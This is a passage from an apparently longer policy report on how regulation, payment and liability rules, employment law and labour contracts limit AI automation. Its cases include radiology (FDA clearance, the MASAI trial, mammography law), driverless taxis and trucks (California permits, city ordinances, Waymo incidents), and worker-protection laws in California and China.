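Clearance is fast partly because the FDA requires little evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for studies of every AI device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The FDA can accept limited evidence more easily when a doctor also reads the scan and can catch the software's mistakes. Clearing software to read scans without a doctor would require evidence that most developers have never had to collect.

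### Software that reads alone

The FDA has cleared a few programs to work without a doctor. The best known, IDx-DR, is outside radiology and examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Mousa describes the conditions for its use: the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of that damage, the clinic must supply two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and the software must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils them. An autonomous program must be able to detect cases it cannot assess reliably, a requirement that does not apply to assistive tools.

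Europe has gone further with breast screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark, which lets a company sell a product across the EU, for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. All other exams still go to at least one radiologist. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, calls the mark the first of its kind. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening exams are normal, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026). The software will clear fewer than that, because many normal exams do not look clearly normal.

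The CE mark may not be enough even in Germany, Vara's home country. The country's screening programme has required two independent radiologists to interpret each mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Unless the programme changes that rule, its clinics cannot use the software to send out results that nobody has checked.

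### The reader US law requires

The United States has a similar rule in the Mammography Quality Standards Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to raise the quality of breast imaging, long before AI could read a mammogram. The Act (govinfo, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*) requires a certified physician to interpret each mammogram and sign a written report. Even if the FDA cleared a program to read mammograms without a physician, clinics covered by the Act could not use it that way until Congress amended the law.

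Under the FDA's regulation, in eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards*, that physician needs a state medical licence, either specialist certification or at least three months of formal training, and 60 hours of education in mammography. To stay qualified, the physician must interpret at least 960 exams every two years, or about nine a week. The regulation sets no minimum time per exam, so the Act requires a human reader without fixing how much work that person does on each one.

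Most other imaging has no equivalent federal statute, but payment rules have a similar effect. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, divides the fee for a scan into one part for producing the image and another for a physician's interpretation. A hospital that stopped using physicians to interpret scans would lose the interpretation fee.

From 2001, Medicare also paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used an early form of computer-aided detection alongside their own reading, and by 2010 about 74% of US mammograms involved it, Mousa reports. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Hospitals had adopted a tool of little value within a decade because Medicare paid for it, so slow adoption of a better tool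 may be due to a lack of payment as much as to regulation.

Medicare is again paying for some AI analysis. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools*, reports that hospitals can bill for Qure.ai programs that look for lung nodules and signs of heart disease on chest scans taken for other reasons. Such payments give hospitals a reason to add software but do not give them a reason to remove the radiologist.

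### What the Swedish trial tested

The strongest evidence about reducing the human role comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is common in Europe. In the other group, software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The readers could also see the software's findings.

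Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group. The rest were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. In earlier results, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI cut the reading workload by 44% and did not significantly increase false positives.

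The 44% reduction in readings follows almost directly from the design. If a tenth of exams score 10 and get a second reading, the AI group averages 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2, a 45% cut. The reduction could not have exceeded 50%, because a radiologist read every exam. American clinics generally use one reader already, so the same scheme would not reduce their readings.

MASAI therefore supports replacing the second radiologist with software. It cannot show what would happen if no radiologist read an exam, because it had no group in which software cleared exams alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some idea of the risk. In past exams, the newer version of one commercial model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older version to 87.1%. If nobody had read the exams below the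 top score, the programme would have missed about one in 15 of those cancers with the newer version and one in eight with the older. Letting software clear only the lowest-scoring exams would miss fewer cancers but save less time.

Trial evidence also ages quickly. MASAI tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software. The trial began enrolling women in 2021 and reported its full results almost five years later, partly because researchers had to wait about two years after each screening to learn which cancers it had missed. More computing power cannot shorten that wait. If a regulator required such a trial for each major version, it would be approving software several generations old.

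Testing on archived scans is faster because the outcomes are already known. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from England's National Health Service, counting cancers that doctors diagnosed up to 39 months later. The system detected 54.1% of them and the first human reader detected 43.7%. In a simulation, using the system in place of the second reader cut reading time by 32%. But tests on archived scans cannot show how radiologists behave when they use the software, or how well it works with new equipment. When the researchers ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the images differed enough from the archived ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging an exam.

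### The arithmetic of human sign-off

Suppose checking the software's reading takes a radiologist a fraction r of the time needed to read the exam unaided. Output per radiologist hour can then rise by a factor of at most 1/r. If checking takes a quarter of the original time, the radiologist can sign off at most four times as many exams per hour, even if the software is instant and never wrong.

Imperfect software lowers the gain further. If the radiologist rejects one reading in ten and starts again, the average human time is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 of the original, and output rises less than threefold. Better software can eliminate the time spent redoing readings, but the radiologist would still spend 0.25 of the original time checking them.

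So far r has not always been below 1. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which an AI tool made radiologists more accurate but no faster. Reading took 149 seconds with the tool and 146 without it. The radiologists read the whole image and also looked at the software's marks. A program that drafts the report might save more time, but the FDA has not yet cleared this kind of product.

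US mammography law doesn't stop r from falling close to zero, because a physician could glance at each image and sign, but the check would then offer little protection. Mousa describes a 2004 experiment in which specialists using an early detection program found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while others reading the same films without it found 68%. The gap was widest where the program had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the absence of a warning as reassurance. That software was primitive, but more accurate software could make the problem worse by giving readers less practice at catching errors. Any sign-off rule faces this trade-off between speed and protection, including the one for doctors who review AI prescription renewals in Utah.

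Reading is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of radiologists at three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went to supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and similar work. If reading takes a share s of working time and nothing else changes, the limit on output is 1/(1 − s + s × r):

| Checking time, r | Radiologist who only reads | Radiologist who reads 36% of the time |
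|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.22 times |
| 0.25 | 4 times | 1.37 times |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.48 times |
| 0 (no sign-off) | No human limit | 1.56 times |

Abolishing a sign-off rule with r at 0.25 would raise the hospital radiologist's limit only from 1.37 to 1.56, about 14%, but it would remove the limit altogether for someone who reads scans remotely all day. Remote reading has become more common since 2012, so the 36% figure probably understates how much the rule matters today.

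A rule can also require human sign-off for only some cases. If software clears 60% of exams alone and radiologists check the other 40% in a quarter of the original time per exam (r = 0.25), total human time falls to a tenth, and the limit on a full-time reader's output rises from fourfold to tenfold. An economic model can represent all of these rules by setting a minimum amount of human labour per unit of output for each permitted task. That minimum is the full original amount if AI is excluded and zero if automation is unrestricted.

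### Why radiologists are still in demand

Radiologists have done well in the decade since Hinton's advice. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at their highest ever, according to Mousa. Average pay was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by a little over a third in that time, so real pay rose by about a tenth.

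AI may have automated some work despite these figures. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, yet no radiologists lost their jobs. Across the US, imaging per insured patient grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008 as results came back faster and doctors ordered more scans. If sign-off lets each radiologist handle four times as many exams, employment falls only if demand grows less than fourfold.

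Some hospital leaders blame regulation for the fact that AI has not replaced radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace a great many of them. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an AuntMinnie article from a company that sells imaging software, quotes Katz's claim and rejects it. The article also reports that only about half of US radiologists use AI. Hospitals have been free to buy hundreds of cleared assistive tools for years, so neither the FDA nor mammography law can explain why the other half use none.

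The tools' own limits are part of the reason. Most of them answer one question about one type of scan, and Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but a minority of scans. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developer did not use. Of the models with disclosed test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at just one hospital. Buyers therefore have to test each product on their own patients, which adds a cost even where the law allows the product. Much of this evidence concerns older, narrow models, and broad ones like DeepHealth's may need fewer separate purchases and checks.

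Liability is harder to classify because insurers write the restrictions, but they do so in response to the law on who pays for a mistake. Some malpractice policies cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers fear that one software fault could injure thousands of patients. Their restrictions would keep a human reader in place even if Congress repealed the mammography rule. A developer can get around them by accepting the risk itself, as the maker of IDx-DR does when a clinic follows the approved instructions.

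Regulation therefore explains little of the slow start, when the software was narrow and hospitals used less of it than the law allowed, but it explains more now. In breast screening, a large trial supports having software do one of the two readings, and Vara's CE mark allows some exams to go without a radiologist, while US law still requires a physician for every exam. In report drafting, developers have a product that could lower r across many kinds of scan, but they don't have clearance to sell it. The physician and clearance requirements will both have more effect as the software improves, unless insurers and hospitals are slower to change than the law.

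## Driverless vehicles: staged permits, fleet caps and required human drivers

US law still requires a physician to interpret every mammogram, but in parts of California, Texas and Arizona a taxi can legally carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The best-known operator, Waymo, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and had about 4,000 driverless vehicles in September 2026, up from 700 in early 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*).

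Federal regulators set vehicle safety standards, but states, and sometimes cities, decide whether a vehicle may drive without a person in it. Their rules differ widely, so software already in use in one city can be illegal in the next. Driving also shows the effect of local law more clearly than therapy does, because a taxi serving Boston has to drive there.

### California's three permits

California requires companies to get three permits in order. The first covers testing with a safety driver at the wheel, the second testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third commercial service, which the state calls deployment. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised this sequence on April 28, 2026. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks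 and Transit* (2026). Trucks over 10,000 pounds, which could not legally drive themselves in California before the revision, must complete 500,000 miles in each phase.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rule, lets a company drive up to 400,000 of the truck miles in each phase in other states if it supplies the same reports on them that California requires. The company must drive the other 100,000 in California, in the conditions where it plans to operate. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements.

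The test miles alone are weak evidence of safety. US road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. If a company's trucks drove the full million test miles without killing anyone, their true death rate could still be as high as three per million miles at the 95% confidence level, more than 200 times the national average.

The rule therefore also requires a safety case, a document that explains why the company believes the vehicle is safe and gives the supporting evidence. It must cover at least 14 areas, according to the law firm Covington. The DMV assesses the document, with outside experts if it wants them, and grants a deployment permit only if satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rule does not define that phrase, so a company cannot work out when officials will be satisfied, even if it knows when it will finish the required miles.

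After deployment, a company needs the DMV's approval for seven kinds of change: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed raised by more than 15 miles an hour, a new area, different days or hours of operation, another vehicle model, and the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. For each change, the company must update its safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks.

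Waymo can put better driving software into cars on approved streets without a new permit, whereas developers of medical devices may need a new clearance after retraining a model. Extra computing power can therefore improve driving on those streets straight away, but expansion to new roads and cities has to wait for testing and review.

### How long the testing takes

Suppose that each test truck covers 100,000 miles a year, an illustrative figure. The time needed then depends on how many trucks a company has:

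| Test fleet | Both phases (1,000,000 miles) | California minimum only (200,000 miles) | A later permit change (250,000 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trucks | 1 year | 10 weeks | 3 months |
| 100 trucks | 5 weeks | 1 week | 9 days |

The driving isn't expensive either. At an average of 50 miles an hour, the 500,000 miles with a safety driver take 10,000 hours. Tesla has offered safety operators in New York $25 to $30 an hour, according to Khalifeh's *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (2026). At the higher rate, pay for the whole phase would total $300,000. Truck drivers may cost more, but test trucks can carry freight. By September 2026, Kodiak AI, one of the first two companies with a California truck permit, was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles during its tests, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*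 (2026).

For a large fleet, official review takes longer than the required driving. The DMV has 30 business days to say whether a deployment application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections. It cannot approve driverless service until 30 days after a public notice. Kodiak received its first permit, for testing with a safety driver, about three and a half months after the state adopted the rule (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California*). If all three permits took that long, review would add ten and a half months. A company with 100 trucks would then need about a year to meet the rule, and one with ten trucks just under two years, if the DMV accepted each safety case the first time.

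### The years before the rule

Writing the rule took much longer. California's legislature gave the DMV power to regulate autonomous vehicles in 2012 (Newsom 2023, *AB 316 Veto Message*). The DMV began approving applications for driverless light vehicles on April 2, 2018, but heavy trucks had to wait another eight years (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*).

State records conflict on which autonomous delivery vehicles California allowed in 2019. The milestones page lists December 16, 2019 as the date when the state allowed those of more than 10,001 pounds. California DMV's *California Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes the same decision as covering vehicles below that weight, with heavier ones still excluded. The second version must be right, because the 2026 rule lifted that exclusion. The ban on heavy trucks lasted another six years and four months after the 2019 decision.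 Developing the 2026 rule took about three years, with workshops in 2023, a first draft on August 30, 2024, and four rounds of public comment.

California's legislature twice passed bills to stop heavy trucks from driving without a person on board, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. According to Newsom's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy autonomous vehicles by the second veto, and California was the only state actively prohibiting them.

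California's six-year prohibition delayed truck automation by less than six years, because for most of that time the trucks were not ready to drive alone. Of the two companies with California permits, Aurora launched its autonomous truck service in Texas in May 2025, according to a TechCrunch report summarised on the Chinese site Sina by 铅笔如有神助 (2026) in *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批*. California's rule did not apply in Texas, yet Kodiak had not launched its driverless long-haul service there by September 2026, when its safety case was 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

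If meeting the rule takes one to two years from April 2026, driverless freight will reach California about two to three years after Aurora's launch in Texas. Most of that gap comes from how long the state took to make the rule. If California had adopted the same rule in 2019, developers could have driven the test miles there while still improving the software, and might have received their permits soon after the trucks were ready.

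The gap could still grow, because on August 5, 2026 the truckers' union Teamsters California asked a court to repeal the rule (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks. A review lag taken from the text of the rule would be one or two years, which omits the risk of repeal and the years the state spent writing the rule. A model needs a separate delay for work that the law bans until regulators write a rule allowing it.

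### A person in every vehicle

In September 2026 four Minneapolis city councillors, nearly a third of the council, proposed an ordinance requiring every self-driving car to carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor". The monitor would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would earn at least the minimum wage. The ordinance would take effect in October 2027 if the council passed it. Rogelberg reports that a Waymo manager called the proposal a "de facto ban" and that the mayor had not endorsed it.

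Waymo's description is mostly accurate on labour. The figures below are the hours of human work needed for each hour a vehicle is in service, excluding cleaning, charging and repairs. The ratios for remote operators, who help vehicles from a control room, are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Human hours per vehicle hour | Driving labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver | 1 | None |
| Monitor in every vehicle | 1 | None |
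| One remote operator for 3 vehicles | 0.33 | 67% |
| One remote operator for 10 vehicles | 0.1 | 90% |
| One remote operator for 50 vehicles | 0.02 | 98% |

If a human must monitor the vehicle for the whole trip, automation saves no labor time, just as it saves none in radiology when checking a scan takes as long as reading it. The company might still save a little by paying monitors less than drivers. If a driver cost $30 an hour and a monitor $25, it would save a sixth of the pay but would also have to buy the sensors and software. The system might make rides safer, but few companies would buy it for that reason alone.

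Requiring a human on board also limits how long a truck can operate. Federal rules generally allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving in a shift. A truck with one person who has to stay alert would sit idle for much of the day, while a driverless truck could stop only for fuel and inspection. Under the bills that Newsom vetoed, freight companies would have lost those extra hours and also had to pay a driver.

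New York also requires a person at the wheel, but only as part of its approval for testing. A company needs permission from the city and the state. Waymo, which has the only city permit, submitted 10 reports and met officials more than 20 times, according to Khalifeh. Governor Kathy Hochul nevertheless withdrew support for a bill that would have let Waymo launch a service elsewhere in the state.

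Tesla has driven its Cybercabs around New York City without any such permit. City officials say it doesn't need one because the cars there use a Level 2 system, which assists the driver and which a person must watch at all times. Waymo's system is Level 4, which means it can do all the driving by itself. Tesla's approach is a form of leakage because it avoids the rules for autonomous vehicles, but it replaces no labour while every car still needs a person in it. California has tried to make avoiding those rules harder. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle counts as autonomous.

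### Fleet caps and remote operators

In Washington, DC, Councilmember Charles Allen proposed allowing driverless taxis in limited numbers. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes the November 9, 2026 version of the bill, which would have limited each operator to 200 vehicles and the whole city to 800. An earlier draft let the city's transport department raise the cap, but the revised bill would have required a new law to do so.

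Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles provide more than half a million rides a week, or about 125 each. At that rate, 800 vehicles could provide about 100,000 rides a week in Washington. A company can meet a mileage requirement sooner by adding vehicles, but under a fleet cap it can grow only by getting more rides out of each one. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and maintenance keep perhaps a third of a fleet off the road at any time, so better operations could add some rides. Human drivers would still provide any rides the capped fleet couldn't, however good the software became.

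Allen's bill would also have limited remote operators' hours and required them to hold a driving licence. It would have fixed the size of the fleet but let a city department decide how many vehicles one operator could support. That ratio would have determined how much labour each ride saved. With one operator for every three vehicles, rides would still have needed a third of the driving labour, and with one for every 50 they would have needed almost none.

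The bill's fees would have mattered less. At 50,000 miles a year, a charge of 7.5 cents a mile is $3,750 per vehicle, far below a driver's annual pay. The bill also limited review delays by treating applications for driverless testing permits or commercial service as approved if the transport department missed its deadline. But companies first had to spend at least 90 days testing and drive 75,000 driverless miles in the District, and the city had to fund the programme. Rogers thought paid service was unlikely before 2028 even if the council passed the bill that year.

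According to Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, the council's transport committee killed a bill on November 12 that would have allowed a capped fleet of autonomous vehicles in the city. The bill would also have given ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively, so its defeat left them with neither that right nor the cap. For the companies, a small permitted fleet would have been worth more than continued exclusion.

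### The safety evidence

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company made the comparison itself, but Rogelberg reports that a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a lower crash rate. If Waymo's figure is right, a rule that keeps its cars off city streets leads to more injuries. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, at the average American rate, 270 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths.

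On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and said its cars had kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collision or injury, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The ban covers both driverless testing and commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), but Waymo's cars still run on city streets.

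The crash data and the DMV's finding are compatible. A car can have an excellent average crash record and still handle work zones badly, because the average mostly reflects ordinary driving. Road workers have little protection from a vehicle that enters a closed lane at freeway speed. A software mistake also tends to recur across a fleet. When a power outage knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in 2025, Waymo vehicles blocked streets and the company had to suspend service for a time, a kind of failure that a count of injury crashes leaves out.

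Recalls carry a similar risk. The California rule lets the DMV immediately suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall that concerns their driving system, so one software defect could take a whole fleet off the road overnight. No rule for human drivers could have that effect. In November 2026 the car news site Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

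Instead of suspending a permit, the DMV can reduce a company's fleet, restrict its roads or hours, or require a person in each vehicle. The DMV lifts the restriction only after the company shows that it has fixed the problem, and the rule sets no date for this. The share of driving that the law allows to be automated can therefore fall as well as rise, and a model that treats approval as permanent will overstate it, especially in the first years of a new service.

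### Where driverless vehicles operate

Trucks give the clearest evidence that law affects where automation happens. Texas, Arizona and Michigan already let freight trucks drive without a safety driver, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora's routes connect Texas cities with one another and with Phoenix, but none continues into California. The desert highway looks much the same on either side of the Arizona border, so roads and weather cannot explain why the routes stop there. Popa reports that the ban had kept both Aurora and Kodiak out of California for years. Even after the rule change, Texas remained the centre of driverless trucking, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*

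Robotaxis show that strict rules need not drive a company away. At least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules than California, according to FreightWaves, yet Waymo built up large services there. Before the November pause, it offered freeway rides in two California areas, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, as well as in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Companies will evidently go through a demanding permit process where there are enough customers.

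Having no permit to apply for is a much bigger obstacle. In spring 2026 the Massachusetts governor's office removed from an economic development bill a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services. Leaving the law unchanged had the same effect as a ban. The App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, had opposed the provision (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

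These places differ in more than their laws. Boston and New York have snow, which makes driving harder for software, and their drivers are well organised. Minnesota has no state law on autonomous cars, and Waymo was still testing in Minneapolis with fewer than ten cars and a person in each. Winter weather and the early stage of the tests probably explain that small, staffed fleet better than the proposed ordinance, which had not passed. The comparison between cities is therefore weaker evidence of the law's effect than the comparison between trucks in Arizona and California.

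California's ban on driverless trucks moved development to Texas, so it may have done little to slow the technology. But it did stop driverless trucking in California, because a truck in Texas cannot collect a container from the Port of Los Angeles. A strict state's rules can also affect service in more lenient states. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market after the DMV's order, which applied only in California.

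An economic model can best treat driving as a set of local markets with separate start dates, weighted by how much driving work each contains. If a state with a tenth of the country's trucking bans driverless trucks, the permitted share of trucking falls by at least ten percentage points. The loss is greater in practice, because a truck that crosses into that state needs a driver from the border on, and the freight company has to pay for a place where the driver can take over.

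## Employment law and labour contracts that limit the replacement of workers

Employment law applies to the employer, not the AI system, and makes it slower or more expensive to remove the person who did the work. A freight company with a permit to run trucks without drivers, for example, still faces these limits when it dismisses the drivers it already employs. The task stays within the permitted share, but employers may take longer to use the permission.

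Governments can require employers to give notice before layoffs and to involve a person when they use software to decide whom to discipline or dismiss. They can also limit the grounds for dismissal. Unions can negotiate contracts that keep certain machines out of a workplace. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without a reason or severance pay unless a contract or a specific law provides otherwise.

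### California's 2026 laws

On September 30, 2026, Governor Newsom signed four bills on workplace technology, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Two restrict surveillance, such as software that infers employees' emotions. The other two, Senate Bills 947 and 951, deal with dismissal.

SB 947 applies from July 1, 2027 to private employers of any size and to most public ones. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files. The employer must also tell the employee about the system's role and, on request, describe the data the system used. Unions can waive these rules in a collective agreement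 that contains its own protection against management by algorithm.

SB 947 regulates how an employer decides to dismiss someone, but not the reason, so a manager who concludes that AI could run a call centre more cheaply can dismiss the staff without breaking the law. It does protect some of the manager's own work from automation, because it requires a human to sign off on personnel decisions. Like the mammography rule, it sets no minimum time for the check. The penalty is $500 per violation, about the cost of seven hours of a manager's time at $75 an hour, though courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that no other US state had such a ban and that Newsom had vetoed a different version in 2025.

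SB 951 addresses the replacement of workers more directly, but it only requires disclosure. California already required employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees, and before closing or moving such a site. Under the new law, as summarized in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the notice must also state how many jobs it is replacing, which functions the employer will automate and what type of system it will use. The thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect on January 1, according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly*.

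The extra cost to an employer that automates is therefore close to zero. The existing 60 days could cost about 16% of a year's pay if the AI system were ready on the day of the notice, but a company can give notice while it is still installing the system. A company that gives no notice risks a penalty of up to $500 a day, and existing law can also make it pay wages for the missed notice period. A company can avoid the California notice by laying off 49 people every 31 days, which removes more than 500 jobs a year.

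An earlier version of the bill would have barred employers from discharging affected workers without good cause during a 90-day notice period (California Legislature, *SB 951 (Reyes)*). The May 14 version would have required companies to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for a position (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 951 (Reyes)*, 2026). The final law only requires the state's employment department to report on AI and hiring by January 2028, so companies can still automate a job by no longer hiring for it, without dismissing anyone or notifying the state.

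New York's experience suggests that disclosure alone will reveal little. Since 2025 the state has asked employers whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, and Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer cited AI in a notice in the following year. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 54,694 US job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, and 142,393 in the same months of 2026. New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so a proportional share of the 2025 figure alone would be about 3,300 cuts. Some of those cuts were too small to need a notice, and companies may publicly blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Even so, the absence of AI from the notices reflects how employers fill in the form more than how many people AI has replaced.

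### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

China's Labor Contract Law protects employees more strongly. An employer can dismiss an individual employee if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer must then give 30 days' notice or a month's pay, plus severance, as the translation company CBL explains in *AI layoff compliance explained*. Severance is normally one month's pay for each year of service. Several employers have argued that adopting AI is such a change, but courts have rejected the argument in cases from three cities.

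A Beijing worker surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in 2024 and dismissed him. According to the law-firm alliance L&E Global (2026), the arbitrators and both courts found that adopting AI was the company's own decision, and that the company could have foreseen and avoided the change.

The Hangzhou case concerned Zhou, a quality supervisor who checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. After the models took over his work, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the court found no major change in circumstances and did not consider the lower post a reasonable offer. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety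 persists* (2026) reports that a court in Guangzhou ordered a company to pay a graphic designer 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 it had already paid him.

The legal reasoning has a weak point because relocations and mergers can count as major changes, even though companies choose those too. CBL reports that official guidance also lists restructuring and changes of business model, and that courts have wide discretion. A company that presents its use of AI as part of a broader reorganisation might succeed where Liu's employer failed. The three cases show how courts have treated the direct replacement of one person by software, not AI-driven reorganisation.

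The rulings also do not forbid the automation itself. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully normally owes double severance. After three years' service, that is six months' pay, compared with four for a lawful dismissal with pay in place of notice. After 15 years, it is 30 months' pay compared with 16. The law caps these sums for highly paid employees. A worker can also ask for reinstatement, but the published disputes ended in payment. Because the cost rises with length of service, an employer that wants to automate has a reason to start with its newest staff.

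Article 41 of the Labor Contract Law sets a different rule for group layoffs. A company can cite major technological innovation as grounds for dismissing at least 20 people, or a tenth of its workforce, if it still needs to cut jobs after changing employees' contracts. It must consult staff 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour authorities. A large firm that automates a whole department may therefore have a legal basis for layoffs that Zhou's employer lacked.

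In October 2026, the central government also issued guidelines asking officials to manage the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries and encouraging companies to warn affected workers, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. The text of the guidelines calls for an assessment of employment risks during the review of AI projects that need market-access approval and could cause large job losses. This assessment could matter more than the court rulings because it would let officials delay a project before any dismissals. But the guidelines set no threshold for refusing a project.

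Nobody has yet measured whether any of this has slowed automation in China. Michigan Public reports that Chinese firms are adopting AI on a far larger scale than American ones. It also quotes Cornell professor Eli Friedman, who doubts that the state has the capacity or interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Workers who never bring a claim cost their employers nothing extra, so the average dismissal costs less than the published awards suggest.

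### The East Coast dockworkers' contract

The strongest restriction in the United States comes from a private agreement, the six-year contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents shipping lines and port employers. The contract covers about 45,000 dockworkers from Maine to Texas and runs until September 30, 2030. The two sides reached it after a three-day strike in October 2024 and further talks over automation, and union members ratified it in February 2025.

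The contract continues an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without any human interaction. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment, but they must agree staffing with the union. Press accounts described a guarantee of one added worker for each new semi-automated crane. Such a rule sets a minimum amount of labour per crane however good the software becomes, much as requiring a human monitor in every driverless taxi would.

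The contract does not let employers pay for the right to automate a terminal fully. An employer that tried to do so would face arbitration and possibly another strike, so the clause in effect bans full automation at these ports until the contract expires in 2030. The contract also raises basic pay by 62% over its term, from $39 to $63 an hour. Employers would therefore save more by automating each job, which gives them a stronger reason to fight the ban in 2030.

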